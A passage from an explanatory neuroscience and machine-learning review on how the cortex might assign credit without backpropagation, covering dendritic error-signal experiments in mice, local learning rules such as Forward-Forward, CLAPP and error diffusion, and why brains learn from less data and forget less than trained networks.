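Experimenters usually can't tell whether a signal in a dendrite is an error signal, because they don't know whether the animal would do better if that neuron were more active or less active. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by choosing each neuron's effect on the task themselves. Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT first posted the study in 2023, and *Nature* published it in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The numbers below come from the January 2025 preprint.

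The researchers picked eight or ten layer 5 neurons in each of six mice, all in the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain involved in navigation. They randomly split each mouse's neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+ and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. More activity in P+ turned the stripes toward horizontal, and more activity in P− turned them away. If the stripes reached horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water.

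The experimenters set the difficulty so that a mouse would succeed on half the trials by chance. Accuracy averaged 63% over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The mice learned mainly by quieting the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before. The two groups were mixed together in the tissue and equally active at the start, so the mice could not have succeeded by raising or lowering the activity of a whole region.

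Francioni and colleagues used a microscope to record calcium in each neuron at two heights, near the cell body and just below the tuft. Almost every event appeared at both heights, so the useful information was in the relative size of the two signals. For each neuron, they fitted a line that predicted the size of the dendritic event from the size of the event near the cell body. The residual is an event's distance above or below this line, and a positive residual means that the dendrite responded more strongly than usual for that level of activity near the cell body.

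Two interventions lowered the residual, which suggests that it does reflect input to the dendrite. One was anaesthesia, which reduces feedback from higher areas. The other was activating NDNF cells, a class of inhibitory cells in layer 1 that act on the tuft. The residuals of many neurons together also carried some information about the task. Using residuals from the last two seconds of a trial, a classifier predicted whether the mouse was about to succeed with 57% accuracy, compared with 49% for shuffled data. Using residuals from after the outcome, it distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy.

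The main test compared P+ and P− neurons in two-second windows. If every neuron received the same scalar signal, the dendrites of both groups would respond in the same way when the error changed. They responded in opposite ways:

| Average residual (standardised) | P+ neurons | P− neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error falling, layer 1 inhibition on | 0.06 | 0.02 |
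| Error rising, layer 1 inhibition on | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The difference between the groups is only about 0.15 standard deviations, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance according to the preprint's tests. Those tests somewhat overstate the significance, because the six mice had at most 30 neurons in each group, so the 292 P+ and 240 P− measurements must include the same cells on different days. All six mice showed the pattern, which is more convincing evidence.

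In a second group of mice, the researchers used light to activate the layer 1 inhibitory cells throughout the task. The opposite signals disappeared, and so did the learning:

| | Ordinary mice | Layer 1 inhibition on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, days 1–8 | 63% | 51% |
| Accuracy, days 9–14 | 80% | 56% |
| Rewards per minute, days 9–14 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

But besides removing a teaching signal, the light cut the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies by almost 80%. The researchers recalibrated the task to the lower activity, but a network with so little activity might fail to learn for many reasons. The light also stayed on during every session, so the mice may have learned but been unable to show it. Turning the light on only after each outcome, or turning it off for a final test, would help separate these possibilities.

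### Reading the opposite signals

Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific teaching signals. The preprint calls it the first such evidence anywhere in the brain, which seems too strong given older work on climbing fibres in the cerebellum. For the cortex, the result is the most direct evidence so far that feedback to a neuron depends on how that neuron contributes to the task.

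A simpler explanation to exclude is that each dendrite merely responds more strongly while its own cell is becoming more active. The researchers defined the error to fall when P+ neurons become more active or P− neurons become less active. P+ dendrites would therefore respond more when the error fell, and P− dendrites more when it rose, even without a teaching signal.

Francioni and colleagues found the same pattern in neurons that were equally active near the cell body during rising and falling error. This makes the simpler explanation less likely, but activity can have the same average in two periods and still be rising in one and falling in the other. Swapping the two groups' roles after training would be a more decisive test. A teaching signal should reverse slowly as the mouse learns the new arrangement, while a signal tied to the cell's own activity would immediately reverse relative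 to the error.

If the signals do teach, they raise a problem for theories of feedback. A P+ neuron affects the striped pattern only through a computer, and a random number generator determines the sign of that effect, so neither evolution nor development could have prepared a matching feedback pathway. The cortex would have to learn each neuron's effect from experience, for example by detecting that the stripes tend to turn one way when the neuron fires.

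The signals also followed changes in the error, whereas backpropagation's signals depend on the error itself. If the stripes stopped halfway to the target, backpropagation would still produce a signal to increase the activity of P+ neurons, but a signal that tracks changes in the error would vanish.

The direction of the responses is also puzzling, because the P− dendrites responded more strongly when performance was getting worse. If a strong dendritic response always strengthened a cell's inputs, this would reinforce the neurons causing the decline. The pattern makes more sense if the dendrites mark which cells are responsible for a change, and a second signal, perhaps dopamine, indicates whether the change was good. Each neuron would still receive its own learning signal, but the dendrite would supply only part of it.

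Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, but they list higher cortical areas, dopamine and other neuromodulators, and local circuits as possible sources. They also consider the results compatible with difference target propagation. Burst models and dendritic target propagation predict neuron-specific signals too. Because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment doesn't show how an error would reach cells several stages further back, a problem that backpropagation solves well.

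### Dendrites during corrected movements

Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, recorded from layer 5 neurons in a part of the frontal cortex that plans movements while mice learned a licking task. A low tone was the cue to lick the left spout, and a high tone the right. After a short delay, a third sound signaled that the mouse could lick. The researchers usually imaged the neurons' tuft dendrites one day and their cell bodies the next.

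Once the mice had mastered the task, the experimenters moved both spouts 1 millimetre to the right, which put the left spout in the tongue's old path to the right one. On trials that called for a lick to the right, mice now aimed right but hit the left spout 42% of the time, up from 6%. Over the following sessions, they learned a new path.

The mice tried again after 54% of these misses, aiming further to the right. After the rest, they gave up or licked the wrong way. Both kinds of trial contained the same error and ended in the same 15-second timeout, so a pure error signal should have appeared in both. Scheib and colleagues measured activity along the pattern that best separated successful licks from corrected misses, where negative values resemble a corrected miss:

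| | Tufts | Cell bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Successful first lick | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Miss, then correction | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Miss, no correction | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The tufts responded strongly only when the mouse corrected itself, and a small subset of dendrites accounted for much of the response. The responses of the cell bodies hardly differed between corrected and uncorrected misses. The tuft signal peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick touched a spout and lasted about another half second, so most of it came too late to guide the correction. That timing would suit a signal that changes synapses. A corrected miss is also a useful moment to learn, because the brain has information about both the failed movement and a better one.

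With learning, the responses of task-related tufts on correct trials fell by 18%, while those of cell bodies rose by 12%. Tuft activity is therefore not just a copy of the cell's output.

The study didn't test whether the signals cause learning. Scheib and colleagues cite other recent work in which suppressing activity in layer 1 of the same area stopped mice from relearning context-dependent rules, but that suppression too could have disturbed more than a teaching signal. They also couldn't trace individual dendrites to their cell bodies, so they compared a population of dendrites with a population of cell bodies, not the dendrites and cell body of each neuron. Because nobody knows which way each neuron moves the tongue, the recordings can't show whether its dendritic signal had the right sign.

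## Learning rules with no error sent backward

Some theories don't require feedback that reflects each neuron's effect on the output. Instead, synapses learn from regularities in the signals that reach them, or each layer has its own objective that doesn't depend on later layers.

### Hebbian learning and spike timing

Hebb's idea translates into a product of two activities, x for the sending cell and y for the receiving cell. Later versions add a limit on growth or make the change depend on the order of spikes:

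```
Hebb:            Δw = η x y
Oja:             Δw = η y (x − y w)
spike timing:    Δw = +A e^(−Δt/τ)    if the sending cell fires first
                 Δw = −A e^(−Δt/τ)    if the receiving cell fires first
```

Here Δt is the time between the two spikes and τ is about 20 milliseconds. In 1997 Henry Markram and colleagues showed in slices of rat neocortex that the order of spikes 10 milliseconds apart could determine whether a synapse strengthened or weakened. Such a rule strengthens inputs that reliably arrive just before the cell fires.

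In the two-synapse network, Hebb's rule raises both weights by 0.5 times the learning rate. Both should rise, but the rule doesn't contain the target and amplifies whatever the network already does, so the weights would keep growing after the output passed 2. If w2 is −2 and the target is 0, w1 rises and w2 falls, which pushes the output further below zero.

Erkki Oja's 1982 rule stops the weights from growing without limit. A linear unit that follows it comes to respond to the first principal component of its input, the direction in which the input varies most. Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, showed why this can be a poor choice. They gave a single unit points from two clusters that lay side by side, and added vertical noise. Once the noise was large enough, Oja's rule made it respond to the noise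 instead of to which cluster a point came from.

Stacking such layers doesn't help. Halvagal and Zenke also trained a deep network on STL-10, a set of mostly unlabelled photographs, and then trained a linear classifier to name the object from the last layer's activity. When they made their learning rule purely Hebbian, the classifier was right 27.0% of the time, compared with 31.6% for one that used the raw pixels. A Hebbian rule doesn't make a layer keep the details that later layers need.

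Competition between units improves performance. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) lists a score of 80.3% on CIFAR-10 for SoftHebb, a Hebbian method in which the units of a layer compete to respond. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) describes a visual hierarchy in which every learned weight changes by unsupervised local plasticity. But its designers used labelled images to choose settings such as the number of memory slots, so labels still had some influence.

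### The Forward-Forward algorithm

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. The network sees positive data, which are real, and negative data, which are false in some way, such as a picture of a 3 with the label 7 written into it. Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive data and weakly to negative data. The strength of its response is called its goodness:

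```
goodness:                         G = sum of h² over the layer
layer's estimate of "positive":   p = σ(G − θ)
positive data:                    Δw = 2η (1 − p) h x
negative data:                    Δw = −2η p h x
```

The weight changes are Hebbian for positive data and the reverse for negative data. The factor containing p is the same for every unit in the layer, so no unit needs its own error signal. Each layer also rescales its activity before passing it on, so the next layer can't reuse the previous layer's goodness.

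If the hidden unit of the two-synapse network is a layer by itself and θ is 1, its goodness is 0.25 and p is 0.32. The descent direction for w1 is 0.68 for positive data and −0.32 for negative data. The rule never uses w2. This solves the weight transport problem, but it also means that w1 can't adapt to reduce the output unit's error.

A brain would need a source of negative data. Hinton suggested that it might process positive data while awake and generate negative data during sleep.

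The original algorithm scored about 59% on CIFAR-10. Later variants do much better:

| Images | Forward-Forward variant | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 49.9% | 61.8% |
| ImageNet-100 (larger images) | 73.0% | about 87.6% |

The CIFAR figures come from Chen, who trained the same network with and without backpropagation. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports the Tiny ImageNet figures. The method in the last row comes from *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026). It scored 70.8% on CIFAR-100, just above that paper's backpropagation baseline of 70.2% but below Chen's of 73.2%.

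On full ImageNet, the best Forward-Forward score in Chen's comparison is 51.6%, from a ResNet-18 four times the usual width. Backpropagation gets about 70% with a ResNet-18 of the usual width. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) lists another variant at 25.7%.

Some of the best variants have also moved away from Hinton's goodness. In Chen's image networks, each layer guesses the category through fixed random weights and learns from the difference between its guess and the correct label, so the label must reach every layer. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) found that networks whose layers learn from labels in this general way trailed backpropagation by about 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10. Networks that only raised or lowered goodness scored 31–42%, while backpropagation scored 95–96%.

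Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. All layers learn at once, so each layer's input keeps changing while it learns. Different images also come to produce increasingly similar activity in deeper layers, which leaves those layers with few distinct directions in which to learn. Their proof of this collapse assumes random, independent weights, which trained networks don't have, but they also ran an experiment. They divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let gradients flow within each block but not between blocks:

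| Division of the 12 layers | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 | 53.0% |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% |
| 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% |
| 1 block of 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% |

Blocking gradients between layers therefore accounts for about 26 of the 33 points that separate strict Forward-Forward from backpropagation, and the goodness objective accounts for the other 7. In a smaller network, making each update equally strong in every direction, much as Muon did for feedback alignment, raised Forward-Forward's accuracy from 47.4% to 57.7%, still 21 points behind backpropagation.

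The gap is widest for language. A transformer with 124 million weights trained by backpropagation had a perplexity of 28, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among 28 equally likely ones. Perplexity was 258 with Forward-Forward and 42 when each layer learned to predict the next token itself. Forward-Forward's perplexity was 3.7 times backpropagation's in the smallest model and 9.2 times in the largest.

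On an 8 GB graphics processor, Chen's version of Forward-Forward used 7.9 GB of memory and processed 138 images per second. Backpropagation used 4.2 GB and processed 157 images per second when it worked through each batch in two halves. Chen's version used more memory even though Forward-Forward should save it by not storing every layer's activity.

### Predicting a layer's own activity

The world can supply a teaching signal without labels, because an object in view usually remains the same object from one moment to the next. *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (Illing, Ventura and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a learning rule called CLAPP, which is based on eye movements. Under this rule, a layer's activity should be predictable from its activity a moment earlier while the eyes rest on an object, but not after they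 jump to another object.

```
Δw = ± η × (prediction reaching the dendrites) × slope × input

plus while the eyes rest, minus after a jump,
no change if the layer already distinguishes the two
```

Connections within the layer carry the prediction to each neuron's apical dendrites. Each neuron therefore gets its own teaching signal, though nothing comes down from higher layers. The sign is the same for the whole network.

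Illing and colleagues trained a network with CLAPP, simulating eye movements by showing it patches of one photograph in sequence and then switching to another photograph. A linear classifier reading the trained network scored 73.6% on STL-10, compared with 81.1% when the network was trained with the method that CLAPP simplifies, which uses backpropagation through all the layers. Most of the drop in accuracy came from blocking gradients between layers. Accuracy still rose from layer to layer up to the fifth, so the layers built on one another. On video clips, a version that compared many clips at once scored 41.6%, compared with 36.1% for its backpropagation counterpart. Illing and colleagues stress that CLAPP is not a general method of credit assignment.

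CLAPP has to reverse the sign of plasticity after every eye movement. Halvagal and Zenke's latent predictive learning avoids this:

```
Δw ∝ input × slope × [ −(rate of change of activity) + λ (activity − its average) / variance ]
```

The first term in the brackets discourages quick changes in a neuron's response. Alone, it would drive every neuron to a constant response that carries no information. The second term, which is Hebbian, prevents this by pushing activity away from its average. With another term that keeps neurons from duplicating one another, the rule reached 63.2% accuracy on STL-10 when each layer learned separately and 72.5% with backpropagation through the whole network.

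The model also reproduces spike-timing-dependent plasticity and changes that other researchers measured in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex after altering what the animals saw. Those recordings suggest that visual neurons learn from the order in which images appear, but they don't show that the neurons do so without feedback. The model's first term has the opposite sign to O'Reilly's temporal derivative rule, so the slice experiment by Jang and colleagues counts against this term, unless the Hebbian term outweighed it.

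Local learning may suit the wide, shallow proportions of the cortex. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) trained networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before adding the next. Making a four-layer network 32 times wider raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14.8 points with this method and by 8.0 with backpropagation. The widest network did better when trained layer by layer, partly because backpropagation's accuracy fell late in training. In one run, accuracy peaked at 78.3% with layer-by-layer training and 77.4% with backpropagation. Making an eight-layer network 16 times wider raised accuracy by 12.0 points with layer-by-layer training and by only 0.1 with backpropagation, which left the two methods almost level. But each layer still learned by backpropagation through a small network of its own,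 so the study tested learning without errors passed between layers, not learning by Hebbian synapses.

### Error diffusion

Error diffusion, which Isamu Kaneko proposed around 2000, does use the output error, but sends it straight to every layer without passing it through any weights. The wiring determines the sign. Each layer has an excitatory stream p and an inhibitory stream n, and no weight can be negative:

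```
excitatory stream:   p_next = φ( p W_pp − n W_np )
inhibitory stream:   n_next = φ( n W_nn − p W_pn )

signal to a cell in p:   target − output
signal to a cell in n:   output − target
```

Each of the two streams, p and n, excites itself and inhibits the other, so more activity in p raises p and lowers n in every later layer. If the network has a single output, a cell's stream and the output error are enough to determine whether the cell should be more or less active. In the two-synapse network, the hidden unit would belong to p if w2 is positive and to n if it is negative, so w1 would change in the right direction in both cases.

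With several outputs, some may need to rise while others need to fall. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) assigned each hidden cell to one output and sent it only that output's error. The network classified 96.7% of handwritten digits and 61.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 97.6% and 69.1% for direct feedback alignment with weights of either sign. The method needed careful adjustment. Without subtracting each category's average error, accuracy fell to 13.8% on the photographs but hardly changed on the digits.

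It did better at controlling simulated bodies, where the first three scores below come from. Craftax is an open-ended exploration game.

| Task | Error diffusion | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,494 | 3,520 |
| Ant | 6,891 | 6,740 |
| Humanoid | 6,670 | 8,478 |
| Craftax | 20.9 | 27.0 |

Scores varied widely between runs, especially on Humanoid. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the error signal may be too coarse for tasks like Craftax, which require precise credit assignment over time.

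They also describe the network as obeying Dale's principle, under which a neuron's synapses are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. The network's weights never change sign, but every cell excites one stream and inhibits the other. A pyramidal neuron could do this only through local inhibitory cells. Obeying the principle need not reduce accuracy. *The brain as a blueprint* describes networks that obey it and learn as efficiently as ordinary ones when trained with backpropagation, provided inhibition centres and rescales the excitatory signals.

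### Adaptive resonance theory

Adaptive resonance theory, which Grossberg introduced in 1976 and later developed with Carpenter, treats learning as a search for a stored pattern that fits the input. In a common version, the search goes like this:

```
choose:       the category whose stored pattern w best fits the input I
match:        m = |I ∧ w| / |I|
if m ≥ ρ:     learn, moving w toward I ∧ w
if m < ρ:     reject this category and try the next
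none fits:    open a new category for I
```

The symbol ∧ denotes the features that the input and the stored pattern share, and the bars denote the number of those features. Feedback from the category carries its stored pattern down as an expectation. When the match is good, the two levels reinforce each other, which Grossberg calls resonance. The weights change only during resonance.

Suppose an input has five features and a category's stored pattern contains four of them, so the match is 0.8. If the vigilance ρ is 0.7, the category accepts the input and learns from it. If ρ is 0.9, the network rejects the category and, if no other fits, creates a new one that stores all five features. Only the chosen category's weights change, so the network can learn an example in a single presentation. A mismatch produces one reset signal for the whole category layer, not a separate error for each neuron.

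ARTMAP, a supervised version of adaptive resonance theory, raises its vigilance (how closely an input must match a category) after a wrong answer until it finds or creates a better category. In 1991 Carpenter, Grossberg and John Reynolds tested it on a database of 8,124 mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes. After training on less than half of the mushrooms, it distinguished edible from poisonous ones without error, and they reported that it learned orders of magnitude faster than alternative methods.

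The mushroom database, however, already lists useful attributes such as odour. If the features were pixels, a photograph of a dog shifted slightly to one side might share few pixel values with the stored pattern. Earlier stages would have to turn the pixels into better features, but the category rule doesn't explain how to train those stages.

### Columns that learn whole objects

Jeff Hawkins and colleagues have developed two related theories of the neocortex. The older one, hierarchical temporal memory, concerns sequences. Each model neuron has many dendritic segments, and each segment responds to a small set of active cells. When those cells are active, the segment readies the neuron, which then fires before its neighbours if its input arrives. The segment strengthens if the predicted input arrives and weakens if it doesn't. In 2016 Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins used such a network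 to forecast demand for taxis in New York, and it did about as well as a recurrent network trained by backpropagation through time.

The Thousand Brains theory holds that the neocortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects through movement. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty, the first system built on it. Each of its learning modules receives a small patch of an object at a time and records what it finds at each location:

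```
location:    x_new = x_old + R⁻¹ × movement      R = orientation of the object
learning:    store (x_new, orientation of the surface, colour and curvature)
```

A module can store a point after one observation, without changing the other points it has stored. Leadholm and colleagues call this the simplest form of Hebbian learning. To recognise an object, the module keeps a list of hypotheses about which object it is sensing by touch or sight, the object's orientation, and the sensor's location on the object. Each movement and observation raises or lowers the evidence for each hypothesis.

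Modules also vote on which object they are sensing. If one module's sensor may be on the rim of a mug, its distance from a second module's sensor shows where on the mug the second sensor should be. The second module gains evidence only for hypotheses that fit this location, so the modules must agree on the object's position as well as its identity. With more modules, Monty needed fewer movements and was about as accurate.

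The tests used 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty identified 98.6% correctly in familiar orientations and 93.0% in new ones. With noisy sensors, new orientations and every object coloured the same blue, it identified 73.1%. After eight views of each object, or about 600 in all, it identified 88% in new orientations.

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images, each shown 90 times (1.26 billion presentations in total). Monty learned from 1,078 views without a backward pass. But each view was a scan of many small patches with depth information, and in these tests the trainers gave Monty each object's name and exact orientation. Monty's designers also supplied the calculations that turn camera data into surface directions and curvature, whereas the transformer had to learn its features. Monty has no hidden layers to train, so it avoids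 the credit assignment problem rather than solving it. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls Monty a simple, first-generation implementation.

### Performance on broad tasks

The usual objection to all these proposals is that none has matched backpropagation on broad tasks such as language or large-scale image recognition. This was still true in late 2026, and the survey by Al Mubasher and Awad is consistent with it. The results that equal or beat backpropagation come from tasks that use small images, short video clips or simulated bodies.

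Insufficient tuning may explain part of the gap, as Bartunov and colleagues argued for target propagation. This explanation is weaker for Wu and colleagues' language models, where Forward-Forward fell further behind as the models grew.

A theory of cortical learning must eventually explain how people learn language and learn to recognise thousands of kinds of object, but the cortex might not need to send errors through all its stages to do this. Wu and colleagues' network gained most of the benefit of letting gradients cross all twelve layers when they could cross only four at a time. A six-layer network trained with CLAPP's objective scored 75.0% on STL-10 when every layer learned separately, 77.6% when gradients could cross three layers at a time and 80.3% when they could cross all six. Feedback between neighbouring cortical areas could therefore provide part of backpropagation's benefit,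 and each area could provide the rest by learning to predict its own activity.

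## How learning in the neocortex differs from training by backpropagation

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a large language model, and they can pick up a new skill without losing their old ones. The cortex's learning rule could explain these differences, but so could the data each receives, how their networks are built, or what evolution or engineers put there beforehand.

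### The amount of experience

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, estimate that children receive between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, while modern language models often train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. Such a model gets at least 10,000 and perhaps a million times as many words as a child. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a child would need about 1.4 million years to hear 10 trillion words.

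This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which also learn law, programming and dozens of languages. A better test is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears, as competitors in the BabyLM Challenge have done since 2023. They usually train on fewer than 10 million words in one track and fewer than 100 million in another, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026).

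Feng and colleagues used even less text. They trained small language models on speech recorded in the homes of 20 English-speaking families, in videos filmed from the point of view of children 6 to 36 months old. The models then had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, or the more plausible of two everyday situations. Guessing would score 50% on either test. These are the scores of a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights:

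| Training data | Tokens | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| The family with the most speech | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.1% |

The model learned some grammar but nothing measurable about the world, partly because 2.8 million tokens is less than most children hear by age three, and partly because a transcript leaves out nearly everything a child sees and does. For example, a transcript of a caregiver saying "put it in there" doesn't show the cup and the box that the child can see.

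The data mattered even though the learning rule stayed the same. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of simple dialogue written by GPT-4, and these models gained more from extra data on the tests of meaning and world knowledge. Changing the architecture made little difference. GPT-BERT, which had done well in the BabyLM Challenge, scored 67.0% on grammar after training on all 20 families.

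*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists three possible reasons for children's advantage over large language models: the concepts they already have, their use of several senses, and the social, interactive nature of what they hear. None of these is a rule for changing synapses, and a network trained by backpropagation could in principle have all three. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a framework in which the key is how children learn from information, not how much they receive. This claim is about the whole child, so it doesn't single out synapses either.

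The senses probably explain only part of the gap. Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has already taken in more data through the eyes than the largest text collections contain. But children born blind also learn to speak, from far fewer than a trillion words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that competitors have struggled to build models that learn efficiently from pictures and language together.

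Evolution may explain more of the difference. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that much of what animals can do is innate, and that the genome encodes it as rules for wiring the brain. The human genome is too small to list the strength of each synapse, since its 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, or one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. But it can specify cell types, which areas connect, and which signals should trigger learning. Language models also have some built-in structure, but their designers chose it over years, whereas natural selection has shaped the wiring of brains over hundreds of millions of years.

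To show that backpropagation is why language models need so much data, someone would have to train the same network on the same words with another learning rule and get better results. Experiments so far have mostly found the opposite. For example, Forward-Forward did far worse than backpropagation on language. Prospective configuration learned from fewer examples, but only on small tasks. So the gap in data is a good reason to think that the brain has something current models lack, though it gives little support to the idea that the missing thing is a learning rule.

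### Why new learning overwrites old skills

*The brain as a blueprint* identifies the difficulty of accumulating knowledge step by step as one of the main limits of standard deep learning. A network that learns one task and then trains only on a second often loses its ability to do the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A small addition to the two-synapse network reproduces it. Suppose a second input also feeds the hidden unit, through a weight v, and only one input is on at a time. The network has already learned to answer 2 to the first input, with w1 = 1 and w2 = 2. Now it has to learn to answer 0 to the second input, starting from v = 1. If the learning steps are small, the weights end up here:

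| Training | w1 | v | w2 | First output (target 2) | Second output (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second task only | 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Both tasks in alternation | 1.11 | 0 | 1.80 | 2 | 0 |

Both tasks use w2. The gradient for the second task contains no term for the first, so training on the second task lowers w2 even though this damages the first answer, which was already right. Lowering v alone would have been enough for the second task. When the tasks alternate, any damage to the first answer produces an error the next time the first input appears, and training then corrects it.

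The loss of earlier learning can be much greater in a large network, where two tasks may share most of their weights. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add 1 to other digits and then taught it to add 2. As it learned to add 2, it forgot how to add 1. People forget too, but learning the two times table doesn't make a child forget the one times table.

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly (who later developed the temporal derivative model) proposed an explanation called complementary learning systems. In their theory, the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex slowly. The hippocampus stores each experience in a small set of active cells that overlaps little with the sets for other experiences, so a new memory barely disturbs old ones. Later, often during sleep, the hippocampus replays these memories to the neocortex, mixed in with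 other experience. The neocortex changes only slightly each time and gradually learns what the experiences have in common.

Researchers taught a neural network about penguins, which are birds but swim and can't fly, after it had learned facts about other animals and plants. Training it on penguins alone damaged what it had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins in with the earlier examples took longer but did hardly any damage.

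The theory also fits the effects of damage to the hippocampus. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, but he still remembered much of his childhood, as one would expect if his neocortex had already stored those memories.

The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly, though. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues taught rats which flavour of food was buried at which place in an arena. Once the rats knew several pairs, they could learn a new one in a single trial, and they still remembered it even after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. McClelland showed in 2013 that the kind of network he had used in 1995 can also learn new facts quickly if they fit what it has already learned, unlike the facts about penguins that had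 caused trouble in the earlier work.

Catastrophic forgetting is weak evidence against backpropagation in the cortex. The 1995 complementary learning systems theory assumes that the neocortex learns much like a backpropagation network and explains why such a cortex would need a hippocampus. Other learning rules can also cause forgetting, since any rule that changes shared synapses to fit a new example can disrupt what was learned from an earlier one. Adaptive resonance and the Thousand Brains system Monty largely avoid forgetting by storing things separately, but this gives them less opportunity to share features between tasks.

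The order of the data matters at least as much as the learning rule. A language model's training text is usually shuffled, so each subject recurs throughout training, while an animal may spend a whole season on one problem. Engineers who train a network on tasks in sequence often keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones, which is roughly the role that complementary learning systems theory gives the hippocampus.

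### Cortical change without rewards

Many experiments have found that neurons in the visual cortex respond more selectively after an animal learns a visual task. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) tested whether this change depends on reward by giving some mice the same visual experience without it.

Two groups of mice ran through two virtual corridors whose walls showed different natural textures, such as leaves or circles. One group could get water in one corridor, and after about two weeks they licked in anticipation there but not in the other. The second group never got water. A third group saw only striped walls. The researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once across the visual cortex, before and after this experience.

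In a group of areas toward the middle of the brain, many more neurons came to distinguish the two corridors. This happened in both the rewarded and the unrewarded mice, but not in those that saw stripes. Later the researchers added a new leaf pattern without a reward. The rewarded mice learned not to lick there, and their neurons came to respond more differently to the old and new leaves. The same change appeared in the unrewarded mice, for whom the difference between the patterns had no consequences.

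Zhong and colleagues found one clear exception in visual areas nearer the front, where some neurons became active in the rewarded corridor and fell silent when the water arrived, as if they signalled an expected reward. This activity appeared only in the mice that had learned the task.

If the unrewarded changes are useful, they should make later learning faster. To test this, the researchers trained three new groups of mice for five days. The 11 mice that had first spent ten days running past the natural textures without rewards could tell the corridors apart on the first day that they had to lick for water, while the 7 that had seen stripes and the 5 with no such experience could not. By the fifth day, all three groups did well.

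This is good evidence that much of the change in visual cortex doesn't depend on reward. It weakens theories in which a global reward signal drives most of the learning there. But although neurons responded similarly in the rewarded and unrewarded groups, different synaptic changes could produce similar responses. The groups were also small, with 4 rewarded and 9 unrewarded mice in the main comparison.

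Even without reward, an animal can have errors to learn from. A mouse running down a corridor could learn by predicting what it will see next, either through backpropagation or through a local rule such as latent predictive learning, and the experiment doesn't favour one over the other. The mice's training looks rather like that of a language model, which first learns to predict ordinary text and then needs relatively few examples to learn a particular task.

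### Different rules in one neuron

A cortical neuron seems to use at least two learning rules, whereas artificial networks usually apply one rule to all their weights. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *Science*, in which William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses of pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the motor cortex as mice learned a movement.

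Synapses on the basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, while those on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses on the same dendrite. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less but the apical ones were unaffected.

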